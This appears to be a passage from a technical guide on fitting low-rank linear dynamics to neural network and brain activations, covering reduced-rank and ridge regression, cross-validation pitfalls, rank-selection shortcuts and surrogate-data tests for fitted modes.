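In the long run, x₁ has variance 100 and x₂ has variance 1, so the first principal direction is almost exactly x₁ and holds 99% of the variance. But x₁ has no effect on anything, and all the predictable structure comes from x₂.

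With unlimited data, projection onto one principal component gives a coefficient of 0.23 and explains 5% of the variance of the next state. It explains even this much only because x₁ and x₂ are correlated. Reduced-rank regression with r = 1 recovers the true matrix, including its eigenvalue of 0.9, and explains 26% of the variance. A researcher using the first method would conclude that deviations in the state decay almost immediately, although their real halving time is 6.6 steps.

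A few very large coordinates make this problem worse. If one coordinate out of 4,096 has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, it accounts for about 71% of the total variance. A rule such as "keep enough components for 70% of the variance" would then keep only one component. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before the projection helps, but it gives more weight to coordinates that contain mostly noise.

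*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shows how much information can be lost by projecting a language model's activations onto a few principal components. The language model reads sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process in which an unobserved state generates the visible symbols. The best possible predictor tracks a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state. With nine principal components of the residual stream, a linear readout recovers this belief well only in the early layers (0 to 3) and the late ones (20 to 26). With 243 components, recovery is nearly perfect from layer 1 onward, so in the middle layers a good part of the belief lies outside the nine leading directions. Small projections can still be useful, since changing the activations within eight principal components was enough to steer the model's output.

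Reduced-rank regression has its own bias, because it ranks output directions by how much variance it can predict. A direction with variance 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.99 contributes about 0.01 of predicted variance, while one with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.2 contributes 0.04. The method therefore picks the direction with the coefficient of 0.2 first, even though the other decays much more slowly. Without a penalty, rescaling the inputs doesn't change the fitted values, so the ranking stays the same. Rescaling the outputs does change the ranking, so someone looking for slow modes might divide each output by the standard deviation of its residual before step 3.

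### Why reduced-rank regression fails below d

When n is at most d and the current states are linearly independent, the unrestricted fit reproduces Y exactly. The singular value decomposition in step 3 is then of Y itself and has nothing to do with prediction. Héas and Herzet (2017), in *Optimal Low-Rank Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, state that in this case the columns of P are the leading eigenvectors of YYᵀ. With centred data, these are the principal directions of the next states, so the method again chooses directions by variance.

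The training error is then the sum of the squared singular values of Y beyond the r-th, which does not depend on X. In one of their tests, which has 40 transitions in 50 dimensions, replacing every current state with random numbers would leave the optimal method's error curve unchanged.

The rank limit reduces the number of outputs to r, but each output still has d input coefficients, which n transitions cannot determine. The table shows the result for pure noise at width 4,096, with 2,048 transitions, each a separate pair of states. "Kept directions" are the output directions that the model is fitted to predict.

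| Fit to pure noise | Kept directions | In-sample R² along them | Held-out R² along them | Radius of false eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm, full width | 4,096 | 1.00 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 40 principal components | 40 | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.06 |
| Reduced-rank regression, r = 40 | 40 | 1.00 | −5.5 | 0.23 |

Reduced-rank regression overfits more than the full-width fit does along the directions it keeps. It selects the 40 directions in which the next states happened to vary most, where the squared values are about 5.5 times the average, and fits that noise perfectly.

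This is hard to see in the overall scores, because the 40 directions are a small part of the total. Averaged over all 4,096 coordinates, the in-sample R² is 0.05 and the held-out R² is −0.05. A researcher could easily mistake this for a weak but harmless fit.

When the rank is below d, agreement between the eigenvalues from reduced-rank regression and truncated DMD also doesn't independently confirm a mode. In long trajectories, X and Y contain nearly the same vectors, so the principal directions of the next states almost match those of the current states. If they match exactly, the two methods give identical nonzero eigenvalues when k = r.

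### Adding a penalty or projecting the inputs

The usual fix is reduced-rank ridge regression, which Mukherjee and Zhu introduced. *Reduced rank regression via adaptive nuclear norm penalization* (Chen, Dong and Chan, 2012) describes it as ordinary reduced-rank regression on an enlarged dataset. This dataset contains the real transitions and the same d invented ones that produce a ridge penalty with a zero target. The columns of P become the leading eigenvectors of YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹XYᵀ, and PPᵀ multiplies the ridge solution instead of Â. The fit no longer reproduces Y, so the ranking of output directions again depends on how well the current states predict them.

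As with plain ridge, the calculation can use n-by-n matrices when there are few transitions, and *Consistent Long-Term Forecasting of Ergodic Dynamical Systems* (2023) gives the formula.

Chen and colleagues tested the ridge penalty in simulations with 25 inputs, 25 outputs, 100 samples and a true rank of 10, tuning each method on a very large validation set. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and the signal was weak, adding the penalty cut the prediction error by a third, from 12.2 to 8.1. When the correlation was 0.1 and the signal was strong, the penalty barely changed the error (16.2 against 16.0). Activations usually resemble the first case more closely, because their variance is concentrated in a few directions.

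The other fix is to project the inputs, but not the outputs, onto k principal components, with k well below n but much larger than r, and then run reduced-rank regression from those k inputs to all d outputs. With k = 400 and r = 40, this leaves 178,240 parameters to estimate, and n must be several times 400 instead of several times 4,096. This method still selects inputs by variance, but a low-variance direction is much more likely to be among the top 400 components than the top 40.

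*Adaptive Estimation in Multivariate Response Regression with Hidden Variables* (2020) finds that plain ridge predicts better than reduced-rank regression when the coefficients are small or moderate. Ridge is also less sensitive to the noise level. A ridge penalty suits many weak effects spread over many directions, while a rank limit suits a few strong ones.

### Residual streams and the rank of the increment

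A layer that passes its input through almost unchanged has a transition matrix close to the identity, which has full rank. Restricting that matrix to a low rank forces the model to predict that the layer discards all but a few directions of its input.

Suppose the states have 100 coordinates, each with variance 1, and a layer multiplies the first by 1.5 and copies the other 99. The best rank-1 matrix predicts the first coordinate correctly and the mean for the rest, so it explains only 2.2% of the variance of the next state, while the identity baseline explains 99.8%. But A − I has a single nonzero entry, so reduced-rank regression with r = 1 on the increments recovers it exactly.

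For fits across transformer layers, the rank limit should therefore apply to A − I. This means replacing Y with Y − X, running reduced-rank regression as before, and adding the identity to the result. Like a ridge penalty, a rank limit breaks the equivalence between predicting states and predicting increments.

Carson and Reisizadeh already write the residuals of their sentence-level fit in terms of (A − I)h + c, so the same limit would be easy to add there, though it may not suit sentence-level data. Alquier and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which the transition matrix is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a low-rank matrix. They estimate the diagonal part by fitting a one-dimensional autoregression to each coordinate. The diagonal part adds only d parameters and lets each coordinate persist to a different degree. Their prediction guarantee for the plain low-rank model assumes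 that the largest singular value of A is below 1, which rules out a layer that amplifies any direction.

Limiting the rank of the increment, A − I, is the wrong choice when the state soon stops depending on its earlier values. If each state is independent of the last, then A = 0, and A − I = −I has full rank. For fits from token to token or sentence to sentence, the previous section's comparison between the identity baseline and the mean is a reasonable guide to whether to limit the increment's rank.

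Either choice fixes most of the eigenvalues in advance. At width 4,096, a matrix of rank 40 has at least 4,056 eigenvalues equal to 0, while the identity plus a matrix of rank 40 has at least 4,056 equal to 1. In the two-coordinate example above, limiting the increments to rank 1 gives predictions almost as good as those of the true matrix but changes the eigenvalue of 0.9 to exactly 1. Only the remaining r eigenvalues depend on the data, and a paper should report those separately.

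### How much data a low-rank fit needs

Theory promises a large gain from low rank once there are enough transitions. Basu, Li and Michailidis (2018), in *Low Rank and Structured Modeling of High-dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, study transition matrices that are the sum of a low-rank part and a sparse part, meaning one with few nonzero entries. Without the sparse part, their bound on the squared Frobenius error (the sum of squared errors over all entries) is of order

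rd/n.

The corresponding order for a full matrix is d²/n. At width 4,096 and rank 40, the bound is therefore about 100 times smaller.

In *Rate-Optimal Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models*, Wang and Tsay (2022) reach nearly the same rate for data with occasional extreme values, as long as the fourth moments are finite. They scale down any state vector whose length exceeds a threshold before computing the covariances. Their bound replaces n with n/(log n)². This barely changes the rate, but taken literally it would reduce 45,000 transitions to fewer than 400. Their bound, like those for full matrices, is not useful for choosing n.

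Both results still require n to be at least of order d, however small r is. The reason is easiest to see for rank 1, where A = pqᵀ and each of the d outputs is a multiple of the same number, qᵀx. Each transition therefore gives only one equation for the d unknown entries of q, so fewer than d transitions leave part of q undetermined, even without noise.

The bounds also depend on the states' variance in the direction where they vary least. Wang and Tsay assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the state covariance is bounded away from zero. The recurrent network whose states occupied ten of 256 dimensions violates this assumption, and a language model with thousands of nearly constant directions nearly does.

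Simulations by Basu and colleagues suggest that the error is still large at sample sizes people would consider generous. They fitted low-rank matrices with a nuclear-norm penalty, described below, and used the known rank to tune it. With 200 series and 2,000 time steps, or ten per dimension, the Frobenius error was 57% of the size of the true matrix. With 400 series and the same number of steps, it was 75%. With 200 series, increasing the number of steps from 400 to 2,000 cut the error from 80% to 57%, a 29% reduction. An error proportional to √(rd/n) would have fallen by 55%.

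If the true matrix has rank 40 and all 40 directions are much stronger than the noise, reduced-rank regression at n = 10d has an excess prediction error of about 0.002σ² per output, compared with 0.11σ² for the full matrix. But noise alone gives the fitted values a largest singular value of about 2σ√d, or 128σ at width 4,096, and the method can mistake noise for real directions that are weaker than this. In the weak-signal simulation by Chen and colleagues, reduced-rank regression tuned for prediction kept 3.3 of the 10 true directions on average. A low selected rank may therefore mean only that the remaining directions were too weak to detect.

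### Nuclear norms and learned embeddings

Instead of fixing the rank, we can penalize the nuclear norm of A, which is the sum of its singular values. This penalty pushes small singular values to exactly zero, so its strength determines the rank. The problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and the penalty combines easily with others, such as the sparsity penalty used by Basu and colleagues.

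The main drawback of nuclear-norm fitting is computation time. There is generally no closed-form solution, and the standard algorithms compute a singular value decomposition at every iteration. At full width, each decomposition is of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 25-by-25 matrices, the nuclear-norm fits took 17.5 seconds per dataset, compared with 0.02 seconds for reduced-rank regression and 3.9 seconds for its ridge version.

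The penalty also shrinks the large singular values as well as the small ones, which biases the estimated strength of the real modes. Weakening the penalty reduces this bias but lets in more noise directions, so the method tends to overestimate the rank. When the true rank was 10, its estimates averaged 16.5 in one setting, compared with 9.5 for reduced-rank regression. Chen and colleagues propose penalising the singular values of AX instead, with less weight on the larger ones. Their version has a closed-form solution. It took 0.15 seconds and estimated the rank much more accurately.

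Learned embeddings replace the principal components with the outputs of a neural network, the encoder, trained together with a small transition matrix. The encoder can find low-variance directions that matter for prediction and can represent nonlinear features of the state. But its weights have to be learned from the same trajectories. An encoder with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, going from 4,096 coordinates to 40, has about 4.1 million weights, over 12 times as many parameters as a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank 40.

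If the loss measures prediction error only in the learned coordinates, an encoder can minimize it by mapping every state to zero. The usual fix is to train a decoder that reconstructs the original state, but this roughly doubles the number of weights and again favors high-variance directions. Even when training succeeds, the eigenvalues describe the learned coordinates, and retraining the encoder from a different random start may change them.

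## Choosing the rank and the penalty by cross-validation

Ridge regression requires choosing a penalty λ, principal-component projection a number of components k, and reduced-rank regression a rank r. Cross-validation chooses these values by comparing candidates on held-out data. The researcher divides the data into parts called folds, fits every candidate on all folds but one, measures the error on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. This needs fewer assumptions than any formula, but the measured error is reliable only if the fit used nothing from the held-out fold, which is harder to ensure with trajectories than with independent samples.

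### The procedure in order

1. Set aside about a fifth of the trajectories as a test set, and divide the rest into five or ten folds. Keep all transitions from one trajectory together. If several runs start from the same prompt, keep all of those runs together too.
2. For each fold, use only the other folds to compute the means of X and Y, any rescaling of the coordinates, and the principal components.
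3. Fit every combination of a grid of ranks and penalties. Ranks that double and penalties that grow tenfold cover a wide range with few fits.
4. Turn each fit into a prediction of all d coordinates, and score it on the increments in the held-out fold.
5. Average the errors over the folds. Choose the combination with the lowest error, or apply the one-standard-error rule, which takes the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.
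6. Refit that combination on all the folds and score it once on the test set, next to the identity baseline and the average increment.

Step 3 searches over rank and penalty together because the best value of each depends on the other. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of the brain from 111 neurons in another. Cross-validated performance peaked at rank 3 without a penalty and at rank 7 with a ridge penalty.

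Step 4 uses all d coordinates because predicting ten components is easier than predicting 100, so scoring each fit only along its own components would favor smaller fits. Every candidate should use the same prediction in the directions it discards, either the average state or no change. Scoring on increments instead of states doesn't affect which candidate is best, but it shows whether that candidate predicts any of the change in state.

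Some people choose k by the error in reconstructing held-out states from the components. That error never rises as k grows, so it has no useful minimum. *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction* avoids this problem by holding out variables as well as participants, and computing the components only from the remaining participants. This still selects the best k for filling in missing parts of a state, which may differ from the best k for predicting the next state.

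The running sums from the sample budget are enough for the whole search if the researcher keeps them separately for each fold, along with the means and the total squared length of Y. Subtracting one fold's sums from the total gives the training sums for that fold. Once everything is centred on the training means, the held-out error of any matrix A is

‖Y‖² − 2 tr(AXYᵀ) + tr(AXXᵀAᵀ).

The sums for ten folds at width 4,096 take about 2.7 gigabytes in double precision.

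### How held-out data leak into the fit

The most common mistake is to split transitions at random between training and validation sets. Neighbouring transitions that share a state can then land in different sets and, more seriously, the fit can memorise prompts that appear in both.

Suppose half of the variance in the increments comes from a drift specific to each prompt, with no pattern across prompts. With 100 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a linear map has enough freedom to send each prompt's average state to that prompt's drift. A random split puts transitions from every prompt in both the training and held-out sets, so the held-out R² on increments can approach 0.5, though it would be zero or negative on new prompts. Splitting by trajectory doesn't solve this if other runs of the same prompt stay in the training set.

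A researcher with only one long trajectory can cut it into contiguous blocks and use the blocks as folds. Dropping the transitions on either side of each cut, for about as long as correlations last, removes most of the leakage between folds.

A basis computed on all the data leaks in a less obvious way. If 1,000 unrelated states of width 4,096 are pure noise, their first 100 principal components capture about 19% of their variance, by the standard formula for the eigenvalues of random covariance matrices. The same components capture only 2.4% of the variance of new noise states, because they are 100 arbitrary directions out of 4,096.

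Suppose each state barely changes in one step, and a model copies those 100 coordinates and predicts the mean in all other directions. It scores 0.19 on held-out states that were used to compute the basis and 0.02 on held-out states that were not. The gap should be smaller for real activations, which are concentrated in fewer directions. Recomputing the basis in each fold removes it entirely.

Choosing among candidate ranks and penalties is a kind of fitting. If 70 combinations were equally good and their estimated errors varied independently, the one with the lowest estimated error would look about 2.4 standard errors better than it is. This bias is usually smaller in practice because neighbouring ranks and penalties have similar errors, but it is why step 1 includes a test set.

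When there are too few prompts to set aside a test set, nested cross-validation can be used instead. An outer loop holds out one fold at a time, and an inner loop runs the entire selection on the remaining data. The outer folds then give a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure performs. However, as *Establishing semantic relatedness through ratings, reaction times, and semantic vectors* points out, each outer fold may select a different model, so they don't give a single final one. That paper ran the inner selection once more to choose the model it would share.

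### The best rank depends on the sample size

In this hypothetical example, the predictable part of the next state and the noise both have variance 1, and the model uses r directions fixed in advance. More directions capture more of the signal, but each adds to the estimation error, which is r/(n − r − 1) by the formula for ordinary least squares. The missed signal also acts as noise and raises the estimation error slightly, but the table omits this effect because it does not change the ranking. Each entry is the excess error, which is the missed signal plus the estimation error.

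| Rank r | Signal missed | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.25 | **0.34** | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.10 | 0.57 | **0.13** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 640 | 0.03 | no unique fit | 0.18 | **0.04** | 0.03 |
| 2,560 | 0 | no unique fit | 1.05 | 0.05 | **0.01** |

The best rank is 40 with 500 transitions and 160 with 5,000, and it keeps rising until the sample is large enough to support all 2,560 directions. The network is the same in every column, so the increase comes from the sample size. A researcher who cross-validated on 500 transitions and reported 40-dimensional dynamics would have measured how many directions that sample can support.

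The cross-validated rank is therefore a setting for prediction, not an estimate of the network's intrinsic dimension. The earlier check of refitting on half the data applies here too. If the rank selected on half the data is clearly lower than the rank selected on all of it, collecting more data would probably raise the rank again.

### A model procedure from neuroscience

In *Inter-area communication in the brain*, Semedo (2018) used cross-validation to estimate how many dimensions of activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, help to predict activity in the next area, V2. Semedo first fitted a full-rank ridge regression to see how much of the V2 activity was predictable, using ten-fold nested cross-validation to choose the penalty and measure performance. Semedo then used reduced-rank regression and chose the smallest rank whose performance was within one standard error of the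 peak.

On average, 2.2 dimensions were enough to predict V2 activity, and the low-rank fits predicted almost as well as the full ones (0.150 against 0.152). As a baseline, Semedo used a second group of V1 neurons, matched to the V2 neurons in firing rate, which needed 3.5 dimensions. In a separate analysis, V2 activity was more complex than the activity of this V1 group, so simpler activity could not explain V2's lower rank. Removing the three best-predicted neurons left the average at 2.2.

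Semedo then reduced the number of trials. With 400 trials the two targets clearly differed, but with 100 the method found only about one dimension for each. Semedo expected the gap to widen further with more than 400 trials. The table shows the same dependence on sample size. The evidence supports comparing two targets at equal sample size much better than it supports the estimated number of dimensions for either one.

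A study of activations could follow the same design by comparing, for example, two layers or two kinds of text, with the same number of prompts and transitions for each. Semedo fitted the data for each visual stimulus separately, and Wu and Pillow note that the rank can be low within every condition but high across all of them. A rank selected on arithmetic problems alone may therefore be far too low for a mixture of topics.

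### When folds disagree

The error curve is often nearly flat around its minimum, so small changes in error can change the selected rank a lot. With 7,500 transitions, the example above gives excess errors of 0.122 at rank 160 and 0.123 at rank 640. Sampling noise would determine which rank is selected, and ten folds could easily produce a mixture of both. It is better to average the error curves across folds and choose one rank from the result than to average the selected ranks, which may give a rank that is not good for any fold. It also helps to publish the curve with the range of ranks selected in individual folds.

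Wu and Pillow say that the one-standard-error rule makes the chosen rank more consistent across splits, because it drops directions whose contribution is small or uncertain. *Reduced rank regression for mixed predictor and response variables* reports ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, in which rank 3 had the lowest error. It uses rank 2, whose error was within one standard error of that minimum. Repeating cross-validation with different splits averages out the effect of any one split but adds no data, so the repeats shouldn't count as extra observations in the standard error.

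The rule can also choose too simple a model. Some prompts are harder to predict than others at every rank, and this variation increases the standard error even though it is irrelevant to which rank is better. Suppose rank 160 beats rank 40 by 0.12 on every fold, but the folds differ so much in difficulty that the standard error is 0.15. The rule would choose rank 40. Using the standard error of the per-fold differences between the two ranks avoids this.

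### Shortcuts that avoid refitting

Many people keep enough principal components to hold 90% or 95% of the variance. This assumes that high-variance directions are the predictive ones and that the sample is large enough to estimate the dynamics along all of them. The rule doesn't use the next states, and it would keep roughly the same number of components for 5,000 transitions as for 50,000. Semedo found that predicting V2 from V1 almost always took more of V1's dominant dimensions than dimensions selected by reduced-rank regression.

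**Singular-value thresholds.** Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, study how to estimate a low-rank matrix when every entry has independent noise of variance σ². For an n-by-n matrix, the best cut-off keeps singular values above about 2.309σ√n, or above 2.858 times the median singular value if σ is unknown. These constants come from the theory of large random matrices and assume that the rank is small compared with the matrix size. In that setting, the threshold is always at least as accurate as truncating at the true rank, because the weakest real components are too noisy to be worth keeping.

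The median rule is designed to recover the clean matrix, not to predict the next state. Activations also have no obvious floor of independent noise, so the median singular value may be entirely signal. If the singular values of a noiseless 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of states fall as 1/√i, where i is the position in the ranking, the rule keeps only about 250 directions. With ten times as many transitions and the same decay, it keeps about 800.

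In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) use this threshold to choose the rank of the linear models with which they compare networks. They first tested it on the Lorenz system, which has three variables, projected into 128 dimensions. The threshold correctly gave rank 3, even under moderate noise.

Behrad and colleagues later tested the method on a simulated ring-shaped network with increasing amounts of noise. At signal-to-noise ratios of 855, 213, 8.3 and 0.6, the selected ranks were 156, 174, 68 and 29. The drop from 174 to 29 occurred even though the network's own dynamics had not become simpler. They acknowledge that the threshold tends to overestimate the rank when there is little noise, because the median then reflects signal. Recorded activations are close to this low-noise case. Their models also stack several time steps into one vector, so the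 same noise value appears in several entries, which breaks the assumption that the noise is independent.

Harris and colleagues also looked for a knee in the curve of error against rank, but report that realistic data often lack a clear one. They say gaps in the singular values are no more reliable when states are stacked. They therefore fit more modes than they expect to be genuine and score each one individually.

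The information criteria AIC and BIC start from N ln(RSS/N), where N is the number of recorded values and RSS is the residual sum of squares. AIC adds 2 for each parameter, and BIC adds ln N. Both assume independent Gaussian residuals. In the Lorenz test, Behrad and colleagues found that the curves for both criteria had an elbow at rank 3 but kept falling at higher ranks, so choosing the minimum would have given far too high a rank.

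In reduced-rank regression, raising a low rank by one adds about 2d parameters, so AIC adds a direction if its squared singular value in the fitted values exceeds about 4dσ². Independent noise alone reaches that level, so the AIC cut-off leaves no margin above the noise. With 100,000 transitions at width 4,096, the BIC cut-off is about 40dσ², which excludes noise but also many real directions. If correlation between tokens multiplies the variance of the estimates by 9.5, as in the sample budget example, noise reaches 38dσ², almost the BIC cut-off. When n is at most d, the residuals are zero at the highest rank, so the logarithm of the residual sum of squares goes to minus infinity and both criteria select that rank.

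**Rank penalties.** A more direct approach is to minimise the squared error plus a penalty μ for each unit of rank. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, show that this keeps exactly the singular values above √μ in the matrix of fitted values. They set √μ just above the largest singular value that noise produces, which is 2σ√d here when n exceeds d. The method then recovers what they call the effective rank, the number of directions whose signal exceeds the noise. A rank-100 matrix with three large singular values and 97 tiny ones would have an effective rank of 3.

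Signal singular values grow as √n, so the effective rank also rises with the sample size. At width 4,096, a direction reaches the noise level at about 16,400 transitions if its predictable variance, summed over all coordinates, equals σ². The theory assumes independent errors, and most of its results also assume that σ is known. When n is at most d, there are no residuals from which to estimate σ.

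Alquier and colleagues instead use a penalty of C√r, where r is the rank, and set C with the slope heuristic. They increase C, find the value at which the selected rank drops most sharply, and use twice that value. They tested this on 100 simulated series. With 200 time steps and a true rank of 7, the excess error was 1.4, compared with 6.5 for a fit that used the true rank. The penalised fit usually had a lower rank, which again shows that the best rank for prediction can be well below the true one.

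At a true rank of 10, the excess error jumped to 27, close to the 30 of an unrestricted fit, while the fit with the known rank stayed at 8.8. With 500 steps, a similar failure appeared at a true rank of 20. Since the true rank of a network's dynamics is unknown, a user would have to check held-out error to tell whether it was high enough to cause this failure.

**Generalised cross-validation.** This formula estimates held-out error from a single fit, as

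(RSS/n) / (1 − df/n)²,

where df is the effective degrees of freedom. It is cheap and works well for ridge regression on independent samples. For reduced-rank regression, df is harder to define because the fit also uses the next states to choose its directions. For correlated transitions, the formula charges too little. If 5,000 transitions are worth only 500 independent ones, the best rank in the hypothetical example is 40, but generalised cross-validation still treats the data as 5,000 samples and would choose 160 or more. Folds made of whole prompts account for the correlation without anyone having to estimate it.

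A shortcut can still narrow the grid before the full search. At full width it saves only a modest amount of computation, because one eigendecomposition per fold can be reused for every ridge penalty.

### One-step and multi-step scores

All the scores so far measure prediction one step ahead. A fit can score well on this and still be badly wrong about directions that decay slowly. Suppose one direction has a true coefficient of 0.99 and the fit gives 0.94. One step ahead, the error is 0.25% of that direction's variance. After 20 steps, the true component has shrunk to 0.82 of its starting size and the predicted one to 0.29, so the error is 28% of the variance.

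If the aim is to forecast several steps ahead or to describe slow modes, cross-validation should measure the error of multi-step forecasts. Each forecast starts from a held-out state and applies the fitted map h times without correction, and the result is compared with the state the network actually reached. The target is then the total change over h steps, and both baselines must also predict h steps ahead. For states that scatter around a fixed mean, the identity baseline gets worse as h grows, and the mean becomes hard to beat.

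Multi-step scores are noisier than one-step scores because a trajectory with 20 transitions contains 20 one-step forecasts but only 11 ten-step forecasts, which overlap heavily. A single false eigenvalue can also dominate a multi-step score, since a component with eigenvalue 1.2 grows about 38-fold in 20 steps. This sensitivity helps reject unstable fits, but it can make the average error depend on a few trajectories, so the median error over trajectories is also worth reporting.

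One-step and multi-step scores can select different ranks and penalties. A slow direction with little variance adds almost nothing to one-step accuracy, so the one-standard-error rule tends to drop it, while a longer horizon gives it more weight relative to directions that fade quickly. The horizon should be fixed in advance, because choosing it after seeing the results is another form of selection on the test set. For a fit across layers, the horizon cannot exceed the number of layers left, and a poor multi-step score may only reflect differences between layers.

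## Testing whether fitted modes are real

Cross-validation scores the whole matrix at once, so errors in weak directions barely affect the score. A fit can therefore predict almost as well as possible and still contain thousands of false modes. For example, with 40,960 transitions at width 4,096, pure noise produces eigenvalues as large as 0.33.

Anyone who wants to interpret a mode therefore has to test it. The first four tests in the table need only refits, and each needs more refits than the one before. The last two need new data or access to the network.

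| Test | Cost | Can expose | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate data | One refit per surrogate | Structure that the method creates by itself | Real structure with a different cause |
| Disjoint halves | Two refits | Sampling error | Biases that affect both halves |
| Eigenvalues against sample size | Four or five refits | Noise modes that shrink as n grows | Biases that do not depend on n |
| Planted matrix | Dozens of refits | Modes that the method distorts or cannot recover | Anything the simulation leaves out |
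| Residuals on new transitions | One pass over new data | Modes that new data do not follow | Modes that the inputs impose |
| Exact derivatives | One or more derivatives per state | Modes that the network's own update does not produce | Effects that run through the text or the context |

### Refitting on surrogate data

A surrogate dataset has the same n and d as the real one but lacks the structure in question. The researcher runs the complete procedure on it, including centring, projection and the choice of rank. Any feature that also appears in the surrogate fit is not evidence about the network. One surrogate is often enough to expose a large artefact, and 99 allow a p-value as low as 0.01. If each of 4,096 eigenvalues had its own 1% threshold, about 41 would pass by chance, so it is safer to compare the largest eigenvalue of the real fit with the largest from each surrogate.

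The simplest surrogate keeps X and shuffles the columns of Y, which gives every current state a random successor. Fits across transformer layers outperform this surrogate too easily, because the residual stream carries most of the state forward. A more informative surrogate shuffles the increments, Y − X, so that each current state receives another state's increment, as if the layer added vectors unrelated to its input. If the increments have 2% of the variance of the states, spread over the same directions, then at n = 2d the eigenvalues of this surrogate fill a disc of radius 0.14 around 1, and slightly more than half of them would count as growing modes.

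Shuffled pairs are a bad surrogate for a single trajectory with n below d, because the fit still reproduces every pair exactly. If the shuffle makes state 8 follow state 3 and state 3 follow state 8, the matrix must map each state to the other, so it has eigenvalues of exactly 1 and −1. Longer loops give other roots of unity. Without an intercept, on average about half of the nonzero eigenvalues lie exactly on the unit circle, so real data could look heavily damped by comparison. With 100 trajectories shuffled together, the share drops to about 1%.

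Shuffling the states within each trajectory before building X and Y avoids these loops. Each pair's next state is still the current state of the following pair, so the shuffled data reproduce the ring of false oscillations that long noise trajectories create. The shuffle also preserves each trajectory's mean, and therefore the eigenvalues near 1 that come from differences between prompts.

Any real persistence will beat that surrogate. To test for structure beyond persistence, a researcher can generate Gaussian noise with the same covariance across coordinates and the same average correlation across time steps as the data. If every direction has the same correlation ρ from one step to the next, the best linear map for this noise is ρI. With enough data, the fit to this noise therefore shows slow decay at the same rate in every direction and no rotation.

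### The dispute over rotations in motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued for over a decade about what such a test proves. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland and colleagues (2012) recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. They averaged the firing rates over repeats of each reach, subtracted the average over all reaches, and projected the result onto six principal components. They then fitted a matrix M that predicts the rate of change of this six-dimensional state from the state itself. They required M to be skew-symmetric (Mᵀ = −M), which leaves 15 free entries out of 36 and makes every eigenvalue imaginary or zero. The state rotated in the same direction for different reaches, which they took as a sign that motor cortex generates movement through its own dynamics. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* found the same pattern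 in two people with ALS who moved a cursor to one of eight targets.

A skew-symmetric matrix describes rotation whatever the data, so finding rotations in the fit means little unless a test shows that they fit unusually well. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, built surrogate data for such a test. They treated the recordings as a three-way table of neurons, times and conditions (here, the different reaches) and drew random tables from the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one with the same means and the same covariances across neurons, across times and across conditions. The dynamical model fitted the real motor cortex data better than it fitted these surrogates, so the covariances alone did not explain the result.

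Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalysed Churchland's data in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* and were much more sceptical. They found that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak firing one after another, in the same order across conditions. Simulated neurons with fairly arbitrary responses also produced rotations, as long as their peaks came in sequence.

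Both findings can be correct. Suppose neuron i fires as cos(ωt − φᵢ), with the delays φᵢ spread evenly over a cycle. The population's state moves around a circle, and a rotation matrix predicts it perfectly. The recordings would be identical whether the neurons drove one another or each followed the same outside signal with its own delay. This population would also pass a surrogate test. In surrogates that match the covariances across neurons and times but draw each condition independently, the state still traces an ellipse, but it goes clockwise in about half the conditions and anticlockwise in the rest, so no single matrix fits them all. Passing the test therefore shows that the neurons fire in a consistent sequence, which the covariances alone don't establish, but it doesn't show what produces that sequence.

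Other evidence does favour dynamics over a simple response to external variables. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* compared how simple recordings are across neurons and across conditions. In idealised linear models, activity that reflects external variables is simplest across neurons, while activity generated by population dynamics is simplest across conditions. Every dataset from primary visual cortex was simplest across neurons, and every dataset from motor cortex was simplest across conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched this pattern.

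It is still unclear where the dynamics arise. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports recordings from five monkeys whose arms received sudden loads, along with earlier data from two others. Rotations appeared in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position. A feedback loop that includes the body could produce this, so motor cortex need not generate the rotations alone. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, instead attribute the rotations to waves of activity. The debate is now mostly about what causes the rotations rather than whether they exist.

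Token-level fits to language models have the same ambiguity. If a text is a list with lines of about 20 tokens, the states can have a period of about 20 tokens because the text does. Refitting on lists with longer lines would show whether the period changes with line length.

### Disjoint halves and growing samples

Another test is to split the trajectories in half, keeping all runs of a prompt in the same half, then fit a matrix to each half and compare the modes. Matching eigenvalues are weak evidence because false ones can match by chance. When 4,096 false eigenvalues spread over a disc of radius 0.33, the nearest eigenvalue from the other half's fit is on average only about 0.005 away. The eigenvectors need to match too, and two unrelated vectors at this width typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016.

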